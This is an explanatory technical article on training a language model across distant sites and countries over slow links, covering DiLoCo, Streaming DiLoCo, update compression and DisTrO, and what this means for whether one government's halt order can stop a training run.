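# Training one AI model across several countries over slow links, and the reach of a single state's halt order

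## Why large training runs usually stay in one place

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. This computation runs on specialised chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. Developers have mostly kept each large run on one campus, or on a few campuses not far apart, so every chip in the run falls under one country's law. If that country's government issues a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop training, the order covers the whole run.

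A developer that fears a halt order could move the training run abroad, or spread it over several countries beforehand so that no one government hosts all of it. Communication is the main obstacle to spreading it. Chips that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data very often. Whether they can do this from different countries depends on how much data they exchange, how often, and what kind of link connects them.

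### One step of training

In each step of training, the chips process a new batch of the training text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The software compares the predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, replacing w with w − ηg, where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the size of the adjustment.

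Training a large model takes many steps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing AI uses, puts the total at about 235,000 steps.

The simplest way to share this work among many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same average. With K equal portions, the average is (g₁ + … + g_K)/K, which equals the gradient for the whole batch, so splitting the batch changes the result only by rounding. The portions can also be unequal. In an example from *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros,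 2024), one campus has 100,000 GPUs and another has 75,000. The smaller campus takes a batch about three-quarters the size, and its gradient has less weight in the average.

No replica can start the next step until the averaged gradient has arrived. If one went ahead on its own gradient, its weights would drift from those of the others, and the next round of gradients would be computed on slightly different models. The chips therefore move in lock-step, and as Patel and colleagues point out, one chip that runs 10% slow makes the entire run 10% slow. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of the process lags, the rest of the GPUs sit idle. A slow link between two groups of chips also delays the whole run, and a link can be thousands of times too slow.

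### How long an exchange takes

To a first approximation, the time to send a gradient is

sending time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ bandwidth

where bandwidth is the amount of data a line carries per second. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as long as the model itself.

As a deliberately impractical example, Epoch AI considers training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over ordinary internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per weight, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits, which would take a little over four days to send. Each machine must also receive the combined gradient, so Epoch AI doubles this to about 8 days per exchange. With an exchange after each of the 235,000 steps, the run would take about 5,000 years. Faster chips would not help, because they would be idle for nearly all of that time.

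The formula leaves out latency, the delay before the first bit arrives. Over long distances, latency comes mostly from the length of the route, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of glass fibre. More bandwidth doesn't reduce this delay. A full exchange takes the latency plus the sending time. A business internet line with 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency can transfer the gradient of a model with roughly 560 million weights in one second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Latency takes up a tenth of that second, and sending takes up the rest.

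Whether bandwidth or delay matters more depends on what the chips are exchanging. Data parallelism sends one large message per step, so it needs high bandwidth but can tolerate some delay. Tensor parallelism divides the individual matrix multiplications inside the model among chips, which cannot begin the next multiplication until they have the pieces of the last one. If a model with 100 layers needs one such exchange per layer, over a link with a delay of 21 milliseconds, the delays alone add about two seconds to every pass through the model, regardless of bandwidth.

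NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, similarly advises against running tensor parallelism between data centres, because it needs frequent synchronization at high bandwidth. It gives the same advice, for the same reason, about context parallelism (which splits long texts) and expert parallelism (which spreads specialised parts of a model over different chips). Data parallelism can run between sites, as can pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

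NVIDIA also tested this by training a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. Each site first combined its own gradients, so only the combined result had to cross the long link, and the software sent it in chunks while the GPUs kept computing. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. These are a vendor's figures for its own software, and two sites are the easiest case, but they are good evidence that distance alone does not rule out ordinary training.

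Patel and colleagues had been more doubtful the year before. They put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. The disagreement is largely about how long a training step lasts. If a step takes five seconds and needs one exchange between sites, 43 milliseconds is under 1% of it. Their concern still applies when steps are very short or each one needs many exchanges.

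### Distant sites on private fibre

Companies have begun to build on this. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked a data centre in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles and five states away. Microsoft attributes the distance to the need for land and electricity. The two sites share a private network with 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some repurposed. Links within each site are faster still. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a speed of 800 Gbps between GPUs, some 13,000 times that of the home line in the example above.

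Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site's first building only became operational in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, which estimates that it has 369 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 636 MW for Atlanta. Neither of Microsoft's two accounts gives the speed of a training run across both sites, so NVIDIA's smaller test remains the better evidence on efficiency.

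Meta's Prometheus cluster is much less spread out than the clusters it is often mentioned with. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes several data centre buildings in one larger region, and the satellite analysis in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* places them along a single business park in New Albany, Ohio. For a halt order, this is one place. Meta mentions network capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second (a petabit is a million gigabits) between pairs of regions, and it plans clusters whose regions lie hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

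The practice is older than these two projects. According to Lockwood's notes on multi-cluster training, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI modelled a training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. It would draw 10 gigawatts (GW), about ten times what the largest single site draws today. The sites would be near gas power plants with spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them. The run would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens.

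Beyond a certain size, a larger batch hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates that this size is 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which means 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take at most about 4.8 seconds. If communication is to add no more than 5%, each exchange can take only about a quarter of a second.

At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. A 6 Pbps link sends that in 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, so the exchange just fits in the time available. Because the sites pass the gradient around the ring in pieces, each link carries about one model's worth of data regardless of the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would together cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

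This exercise is theoretical, and the batch size in particular depends on a long extrapolation. But the 6 Pbps link is well below the capacities that Meta describes, even though it looks like the least realistic assumption.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the 671-billion-weight model to show how much the kinds of line differ. It keeps Epoch AI's 32 bits per weight and its doubling to cover both directions, and it leaves out latency.

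| Line | Bandwidth | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| Business internet | 10 Gbps | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| MAREA transatlantic cable, all of it | 200,000 Gbps | 0.2 seconds | 14 hours |
| Link in the 23-site model | 6 Pbps | 7 milliseconds | 28 minutes |

A single campus is simpler than distant sites joined by even the best of these lines. Epoch AI notes that more links mean more things that can fail, and that some training methods only work when all the chips are close together. It expects companies to build each site as large as the local power supply allows and to link distant sites when they run out of other options.

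Nothing in the table depends on national borders. A 4,800 km ring could equally run through several European countries, and Microsoft's Scott Guthrie claimed in a keynote quoted by Lockwood that the company's network can combine data centres "around the world". But Patel and colleagues expect training across oceans to be significantly more difficult, because undersea cables often have only 8 to 12 pairs of fibre, compared with hundreds or thousands on land. Even with the full capacity of the MAREA cable, the 72-trillion-weight model would need nearly six seconds per exchange, which is longer than the training step itself.

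A company with private fibre across a land border could, it seems, train in two countries without new mathematics. But laying the fibre takes money, permits and digging, and governments on both sides would presumably notice. Developers who train over slow links instead use existing lines and change the training method, so that the sites exchange data far less often (as in DiLoCo) or send much less each time. The average of the gradients is then no longer exact, and the developer has to find out how that affects the model.

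### Comply, relocate or spread

Faced with a halt order, a developer can comply. The chips stop, and the most recent saved copy of the weights stays on disk.

A developer can also relocate the run to sites in another country once a halt order has come or looks likely. Sending the weights of the 671-billion-weight model once, in one direction, over a 10 Gbps line would take 36 minutes, by the same formula that gave 5,000 years for a whole run. A full saved state also holds the optimizer's running records and may be a few times larger, but sending it would still take only hours. Getting the chips is harder. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Atlanta site at $24.1 billion and assumes about two years of construction for the later buildings in Wisconsin. A developer with no comparable site abroad, owned or rented, therefore can't relocate the run in any useful time.

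A developer can also have sites in several countries already. If those sites are busy with other work, they only make relocation faster. If they are all training the same model at the same time, the developer has a cross-border run, and the sites abroad already hold current or nearly current weights when the order arrives, so nothing has to move. However, relocation sends the weights across a border once, while a cross-border run must exchange data across it throughout training, whether or not any government ever issues an order.

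Epoch AI lists six advantages of distant sites, nearly all of which concern electricity and the grid, and it counts differing permit and regulatory regimes among the drawbacks. It would therefore be a mistake to read today's multi-site projects as preparation for training one model across several countries.

Who owns the sites also matters. Microsoft's cloud covers more than 500 data centres in 80 regions, by the company's own count in TechRadar's *'A new approach'*. Most of them are surely no use for a large training run, but one company controls them all, so a government that wants to stop something there knows whom to address. In an open network, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet, and no single company controls them. Epoch AI thinks governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily while it stays with a handful of large firms, even if a firm spreads it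 over many sites on dedicated fibre. It also thinks open networks limit how far such regulation reaches. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained on such networks had used about a thousandth of the computing used for the largest models of the time.

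## DiLoCo: training copies of a model at separate sites and averaging them rarely

In ordinary data parallelism, the sites average their gradients at every step. If the links between sites are slow, a developer can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the copies. The number of steps between combinations is called the synchronization interval, H, so the sites exchange data once every H steps.

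The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Researchers still test newer methods against it, as Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon do in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026).

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

DiLoCo is based on an older method called local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights w to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient on a random batch. In local SGD, K replicas start from the same weights, each takes H of these steps alone, and then all of them adopt the average of their weights. With H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H covers the whole run, the replicas train separately and average their weights once, at the end.

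Researchers had tried versions of this under several names. McMahan and colleagues used it in 2017 for federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without uploading their users' private data. But nobody had shown in general that K replicas would learn K times faster than one.

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that local SGD needs about as many gradient computations as ordinary training on strongly convex problems, where the error has the shape of a single bowl. This holds as long as H grows no faster than √(T/K), where T is the number of steps. For a million steps and eight replicas, √(T/K) is about 350. The proof leaves out constant factors, so this is only a rough guide to how H can grow with the length of the run.

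The error surface of a neural network is not a single bowl, and the known limits on H for such surfaces were much tighter. Stich cites a result by Yu and colleagues in which H can grow like T^(1/4)/K^(3/4), or about 7 steps in the same example. Most experiments before DiLoCo averaged at least every 20 steps. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues concluded from tests on image models that local SGD has problems at scale.

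*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) set H to 500. It kept the structure of local SGD but used a better optimizer (the rule that turns a gradient into a change to the weights) inside each replica, and a second optimizer to combine the replicas.

### One round of DiLoCo

Let w be the shared weights and w_k the weights of replica k. A round has five steps:

1. **Copy.** Every site sets its replica to the shared weights, w_k = w.
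2. **Train alone.** Each replica takes H steps with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, on its own portion of the data. AdamW keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by roughly −η·m/√v and also pulls it slightly towards zero.
3. **Compute the update.** Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones, Δ_k = w − w_k. The order of subtraction gives the update the same sign as a gradient.
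4. **Average.** The sites exchange their updates and compute Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K)/K. They send each other nothing else during the round.
5. **Take the outer step.** The shared weights move according to a rule called Nesterov momentum:

b ← μb + Δ

w ← w − γ(μb + Δ)

The sites then start again from the new w. Here b is a running record of past updates that starts at zero, μ sets how slowly old updates fade, and γ is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues use μ = 0.9 and γ = 0.7. *SNOO* (Kallusky, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the outer step in this form. With μ = 0 and γ = 1, the outer step replaces w with the average of the replicas, as in local SGD.

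Suppose one weight has the shared value 1.00, and two replicas end the first round with 0.90 and 0.94. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. In DiLoCo, the momentum b becomes 0.08 and the weight moves by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08), or about 0.106, to 0.894. If the average update is 0.08 again in the next round, the weight moves by about 0.152. If it stayed at 0.08 for many rounds, the weight's movement per round would approach 0.56, seven times the average update.

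The running averages m and v never leave their site. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing them as well, but this tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement. Each site needs enough memory for a complete replica and enough chips to train it at a reasonable speed. DiLoCo therefore can't combine many small sites to train a model too big for any one of them. It also means that in a cross-border run, each country's site has the whole model.

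### Why the replicas drift apart

Because the replicas train on different batches, they move a little further apart with every step they take alone. Stich bounds the average squared distance between a replica and the mean of all replicas by

4η²G²H²

where G is a limit on the size of the gradients. One step moves a replica by at most about ηG, so after H steps it can be about ηGH from where it started, and squaring this gives the H². Doubling H quadruples the bound. A smaller step size η reduces it, but then each replica also learns more slowly.

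*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the drift affects error. For convex problems, the best error bound for local SGD has three terms. Two are the same as in ordinary training with the same number of steps, and the third comes from drift. For a fixed total number of steps, the drift term grows with the cube root of H, so making H eight times larger doubles it. The term vanishes if the gradients have no noise, because replicas that start with the same weights and compute exact gradients on the same kind of data stay identical.

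In later work on Streaming DiLoCo, the DeepMind researchers compared the directions of the replicas' updates in language models and found them almost at right angles for most of training. Each replica seems to move mostly in its own direction, with a small component in common.

This may explain why the outer optimizer matters so much. If K updates of equal length are at right angles to each other, their average is only 1/√K as long as each one, or about a third as long with eight replicas. Douillard and colleagues observed this kind of shrinkage when each replica trained on a different kind of text. Plain averaging would then move the shared weights only a short way each round. Momentum adds up what the updates have in common from one round to the next, while the random parts tend to cancel.

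The theory behind DiLoCo is incomplete, and the case for it rests mostly on experiments. Khaled and colleagues prove that an outer step with Nesterov-style acceleration reduces the harm from drift for a given number of rounds, but only for convex problems. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the average update is generally not the gradient of any function, even though the outer optimizer uses it as one.

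The outer step also helps when there is only one replica and so nothing to average. Kallusky and colleagues got better results from DiLoCo with a single replica than with several. In their larger tests of this one-replica version, ordinary AdamW needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality. So the outer step's momentum does more than correct for drift between replicas, and a developer with all its chips on one campus could use it too.

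### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They noted that the leading models at the time were about a thousand times larger. Their machines had 16 GPUs each and were not all in the same region.

In the main test, a model with 150 million weights first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then each trained for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. To make the test harder, the researchers sorted the text by content so that each replica trained on a different kind of text.

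They measured the result as perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Training method after the first 24,000 steps | Sites exchange data | Time | Computing and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | never | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
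| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | never | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same computing, the same number of steps and 500 times less communication. However, the data-parallel run had no outer momentum, so the comparison is partly between two optimizers, and the finding by Kallusky and colleagues suggests that this difference accounts for much of DiLoCo's lead. In the last row, a single replica that used the same computing and data but took its steps one after another did better than DiLoCo, although it needed eight times as long.

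The researchers then varied H from 50 to 2,000. More frequent synchronization gave better models, but the gains were small below 500 steps. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Model quality therefore declined little even at intervals far longer than the few steps that older theory and experiments had suggested.

Adding replicas helped little beyond 4 and not at all beyond 16. With 1, 4, 8, 16 and 64 replicas, perplexity was 16.23, 15.18, 15.02, 14.91 and 14.96. Each replica took the same number of steps, so the run with 64 replicas used eight times as much computing as the run with 8, for an improvement of 0.06. This matters little to a developer with a handful of large sites but is a much bigger problem for a network of hundreds of small ones.

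Other choices mattered less:

- **Data.** Dividing the text at random gave almost the same final result as sorting it by content.
- **Starting point.** DiLoCo could start from random weights, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, and perplexity rose by only about 0.1.
- **Outer optimizer.** Plain averaging and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) both did poorly in the outer step, and Nesterov momentum did best.

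Two more tests dealt with sites that drop out or join during training. In one, each replica had a 50% chance in every round of failing to send its update, and when that happened it continued from its own weights. Perplexity rose by 2.1%, even with the text sorted by content. In the other, the number of replicas changed during training, for example from eight to four halfway through. The model's quality depended on the total amount of computing and hardly at all on when the replicas were available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a later version, Decoupled DiLoCo, as a method for runs that must survive failures.

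The main reason to doubt that these results would carry over to serious training runs was that the models were small. Charles and colleagues have since tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion weights and found that larger models tolerate a long H better than smaller ones.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo sends data rarely, but each exchange is as large as in ordinary training. In the plain version, the chips also stop while the exchange is under way. The sites have to wait for whichever of them is slowest, both in training and in sending. Cagnasso and colleagues put the length of a round at up to

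max(2 × sending time) + max(H × step time)

where each maximum is over all the sites, and the 2 covers sending the updates and returning the average.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize them in turn rather than all at once. With H = 100 and two fragments, the first is synchronized at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for H steps between synchronizations and the total amount of data sent stays the same, but the load on the link is more even. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is an eighth as large.

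The chips also keep training while a fragment is on its way. Suppose the exchange takes τ steps. A site sends its update for the fragment, trains for τ more steps and receives the average. It then applies the outer step to the fragment's old shared weights, which gives new shared weights, w̃. By now the site's own weights for this fragment, w_k, have moved on, so the site blends the two:

w_k ← αw_k + (1 − α)w̃

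Setting α to 1 would exclude the other replicas, while setting it to 0 would discard what the fragment had learned during the τ steps. A value of 0.5 weights both equally.

Finally, the sites compress the updates to 4 bits per weight, with no visible loss of quality in these tests.

DiLoCo needs more memory than data parallelism. A site that trains with AdamW already stores three numbers per weight (the weight, m and v), and DiLoCo adds the shared weights and b. But only one fragment's shared weights and b are in use at a time, so the site can keep the rest in ordinary memory outside the GPUs. For a model with 100 billion weights, the extra memory on the GPUs is then about 2%.

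Douillard and colleagues tested Streaming DiLoCo on models with 35 million to 4 billion weights, mostly with two replicas. At 4 billion weights and H = 100, they reported a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data parallelism. They also trained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 250 billion tokens from the Dolma text collection. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45, but data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Exchanging data only every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and compression reduced it by a further factor of 4. They estimated that training over a 1 Gbps line would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism.

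Four replicas did slightly worse than two, with a loss of 2.47 instead of 2.45 on 250 billion tokens and 2.73 instead of 2.66 on 25 billion. Each step with four replicas covered twice as much text, so training took half as many steps and would have finished in about half the time.

The researchers used a model with 500 million weights to test how late the average can arrive. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers advise a delay of at most 5 steps, because longer delays saved little time. Their main experiments used a delay of one step.

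Later work suggests that the delay is safe only when combined with the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an independent attempt to use the overlap alone, with a delay of 5 steps, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100 and after about 500 steps with H = 30, probably because the whole model received an outdated average at once, whereas Streaming DiLoCo replaces only a few layers at a time.

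For larger models, Douillard and colleagues used a simulator that estimates how much of the time the chips spend computing. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with steps of about 20 seconds, a 4 Gbps line was enough to keep the chips busy nearly all the time, while data parallelism needed about 1,000 Gbps. The simulator leaves out the lines inside each site, and it can't show whether such a model would learn as well.

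It also showed that the required bandwidth can fall as models grow. A larger model has a larger update to send, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it. In the simulation, Streaming DiLoCo needed 2 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for a model with 1 billion weights, and 1.1 Gbps for a model with 100 billion. These figures assume that each step takes 0.1 seconds for the smaller model and 4.9 seconds for the larger one. A developer that used more chips to shorten the steps would need a faster line.

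### A trillion weights over a 25 Gbps line

Consider two sites that train a model with one trillion weights. A 25 Gbps line connects them, and a training step takes 10 seconds. At 32 bits per weight, sending one update takes

10¹² × 32 ÷ (25 × 10⁹) = 1,280 seconds

or about 21 minutes, one way. A site can complete 128 training steps in that time. If H were smaller, the next update would be ready before the line had finished with the last one, and the backlog would grow. So H must be at least 128 for the sending to be hidden behind training.

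This assumes the line carries 25 Gbps in each direction at once. If the two directions share the 25 Gbps, the exchange takes 2,560 seconds and H must be at least 256.

It also assumes that the chips keep training during the exchange. In plain DiLoCo they wait, and a much longer H is needed to keep them busy:

| H | Training per round | Waiting per round | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
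| 1 | 10 seconds | 1,280 seconds | 0.8% |
| 128 | 1,280 seconds | 1,280 seconds | 50% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 1,280 seconds | 80% |
| 2,432 | 24,320 seconds | 1,280 seconds | 95% |

In simulations by Charles and colleagues, plain DiLoCo needs about 28 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for a model with 671 billion weights, 20-second steps and H = 300. The arithmetic used here gives a similar figure, 94%, at that bandwidth if the sites send 16 bits per weight.

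With Streaming DiLoCo the chips don't have to wait for the transfer, but sending the whole model in one piece would make the average arrive 128 steps late, far beyond the recommended 5. In five steps, or 50 seconds, the line can carry the updates for about 39 billion weights, so the developer would have to cut the model into at least 26 fragments of roughly equal size. At one fragment every five steps, sending all 26 would take 130 steps, almost exactly the minimum H.

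An interval of 130 steps is well within the range that worked in the DeepMind tests, although the largest model that Charles and colleagues trained had a hundredth as many weights. Assuming 32 bits per weight is also cautious. If each weight took 4 bits, as in Streaming DiLoCo, one update would take 160 seconds to send, and H could be as low as 16.

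## Compressing the updates and splitting the model: DisTrO and other methods

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each exchange still carries a number for every weight in the model. A developer can also make the exchanges smaller by using fewer bits per number or by leaving most of the numbers out. Alternatively, it can divide the model among the sites, which then exchange intermediate results.

### Fewer bits per number

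Quantization rounds each number to one of a few allowed values, which take fewer bits to send. Two bits allow only four values. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) calculate the mean and standard deviation, σ, of the numbers from one part of the model. They then divide the range from 6σ below the mean to 6σ above it into four equal bins. The site sends each number's bin and a short table of the average of the numbers in each bin, and the receiver uses that average in place of the original number.

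Streaming DiLoCo sends 4 bits per weight, and INTELLECT-1, an early training run over the internet, used 8. Some researchers have tried 1 bit, but at the end of 2025 Epoch AI thought its usefulness at scale was still unproven.

For the trillion-weight model on the 25 Gbps line, compressing updates from 32 bits per weight to 4 cuts the sending time to 160 seconds, so H can fall from 128 to 16. Streaming DiLoCo needs only four fragments instead of 26. Each has 250 billion weights and takes 40 seconds to send, or four 10-second steps, which is within the recommended delay of five. Plain DiLoCo would need an H of about 304, down from 2,432, to keep the chips training 95% of the time.

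### Sending only the largest changes

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out of an update. In the usual version, top-k sparsification, a site sends only the k numbers with the largest absolute values from each block. It also has to send their positions so the receiver can match them to the right weights.

The positions can take up more room than the numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, send 64 numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, because 2¹² = 4,096. A block then needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full block, so the update is 146 times smaller. The shortest possible code for the positions would take

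(1/k) × log₂(number of ways to choose k positions out of 4,096)

bits each, or about 7.4 bits when k = 64. Lidin and colleagues found that a code close to this limit added too much overhead, and kept the 12 bits.

With these settings, the update for a trillion weights is about 219 billion bits, which takes 8.75 seconds to send on the 25 Gbps line. This is less than one training step, so the line would no longer force two sites to train alone for long. But the site leaves out more than 98% of its update, and if it threw those numbers away, some weights might hardly ever change.

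### Error feedback

To prevent this, each site stores what it left out and adds it to the next update. If Δ is the new update and e is the store, a round works like this:

a = βe + Δ

s = the largest entries of a, after rounding

e ← a − s

The site sends s and keeps the rest. The store also picks up the rounding errors from quantization.

Suppose a model has four weights and a site can send only one number per round. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training produces the same update every round (0.50, 0.30, −0.20 and 0.10), β is 1 and nothing is rounded.

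| Round | Store plus new update | Sent | Kept for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 for weight 1 | 0, 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.60, −0.40, 0.20 | 0.60 for weight 2 | 0.50, 0, −0.40, 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.30, −0.60, 0.30 | 1.00 for weight 1 | 0, 0.30, −0.60, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.60, −0.80, 0.40 | −0.80 for weight 3 | 0.50, 0.60, 0, 0.40 |

Without the store, the site would send 0.50 for the first weight in every round, and the other three weights would never move. After four rounds with the store, three of the four weights have moved and the store still holds 0.40 for the fourth, so updates that aren't sent immediately are delayed but not lost.

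In practice β is often a little below 1, so old information fades if it stays in the store. Sarfi and colleagues use 0.95, which shrinks a stored number by 5% per round and halves it in about 14 rounds.

### DeMo and DisTrO

In 2024, Nous Research, a company that develops open models, presented DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet) as a family of optimizers for slow connections. DisTrO builds on the optimizer DeMo (decoupled momentum), which Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma introduced in *DeMo* (2024). A larger group, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), published DeMo at a machine-learning conference.

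Unlike DiLoCo, DeMo exchanges data after every training step. Each message is very small, because most of the momentum (the running record of past gradients) never leaves the machine that computed it. In one step, each worker does the following:

1. **Add to its own momentum.** It computes a gradient g on its own data and sets m ← βm + g. The workers don't average their gradients, so each has a different m.
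2. **Transform the momentum.** It cuts m into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform.
3. **Pick the strongest patterns.** It selects perhaps 32 of the 4,096 patterns in each block.
4. **Subtract them from the momentum.** The rest stays in m and can go out later. This is error feedback, but it needs no separate store.
5. **Send and apply.** It sends the strengths and positions of the selected patterns. All workers combine what they receive, reverse the transform to get an update Q, and set w ← w − ηQ.

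Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares this to JPEG compression, which uses the same transform on images. JPEG always removes more of the fine detail, whereas DeMo keeps the strongest patterns, whether coarse or fine. The transform matters because each pattern covers a whole block, so sending one strength slightly adjusts all 4,096 weights. In tests, DeMo did clearly worse when it picked individual numbers from the momentum instead of patterns. Random patterns worked about as well as waves but needed recomputing at every step.

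The main evidence for DisTrO when it came out was a single comparison. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) compares two training runs of a model with 1.2 billion weights on 105 billion tokens, one using ordinary data parallelism and the other using DisTrO. Both runs took 25,000 steps on 32 H100 GPUs, each of which held a full copy of the model.

| | Ordinary training | DisTrO |
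|---|---|---|
| Data received per GPU per step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

DisTrO reached a lower loss while sending 857 times less data, and it did better on five of six standard tests. It saved no time on these GPUs, which evidently had fast links.

The factor of 857 depends on what DisTrO is compared with. At 16 bits per weight, this model's gradient is 2.4 GB, and DisTrO replaces it with a 2.8 MB message, which is about 857 times smaller. But 74.4 GB is what a GPU would receive if each of the other 31 sent it a complete gradient (31 × 2.4 GB). Ordinary training software usually passes pieces of the gradient around a ring and adds them up on the way, so each GPU receives a little under two gradients' worth, or about 4.7 GB. DisTrO's 86.8 MB is about 54 times smaller than that.

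The traffic is also still heavy for a home connection. Peng and colleagues calculate that receiving 86.8 MB at 100 Mbps takes 6.94 seconds, while a whole step in their test took under 3 seconds, so the GPUs would have spent most of their time waiting. Uploading at 10 Mbps takes 2.24 seconds if a server passes each message on, but about 69 seconds if each machine sends all 31 copies itself.

Nous Research has since made two changes. Machines now start the next step while the results of the last one are still arriving, and they can send only the sign of each pattern (plus or minus) without its strength, which cuts the messages to less than a third of their previous size. The company acknowledges that the copies of the model differ very slightly from machine to machine because the machines never average their uncompressed data.

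Peng and colleagues also reported that preliminary tests suggested DisTrO could reduce communication by 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning. They speculated that the messages might not have to grow with the model. They wrote that they did not fully understand why DisTrO worked, and that models with fewer than 1.2 billion weights did not learn as well with it.

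Later work supports the compression more than the claim that it does no harm to training. *DeMo* reports sending up to 85 times less data per GPU than ordinary training, with similar loss, for models with 300 million and 1 billion weights. It also proves that the method converges under standard assumptions. However, in the paper's comparison with carefully tuned ordinary AdamW on the smaller model, DeMo did worse after the same number of updates. It still did better than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression.

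Sarfi and colleagues found the opposite order. With models of 512 million weights, they measured a loss of 2.83 for DeMo, 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training, so DeMo's perplexity was about 15% higher than ordinary training's. Two of the four researchers work at Covenant AI, which has a rival method, and each group may have tuned its own method better than the other's.

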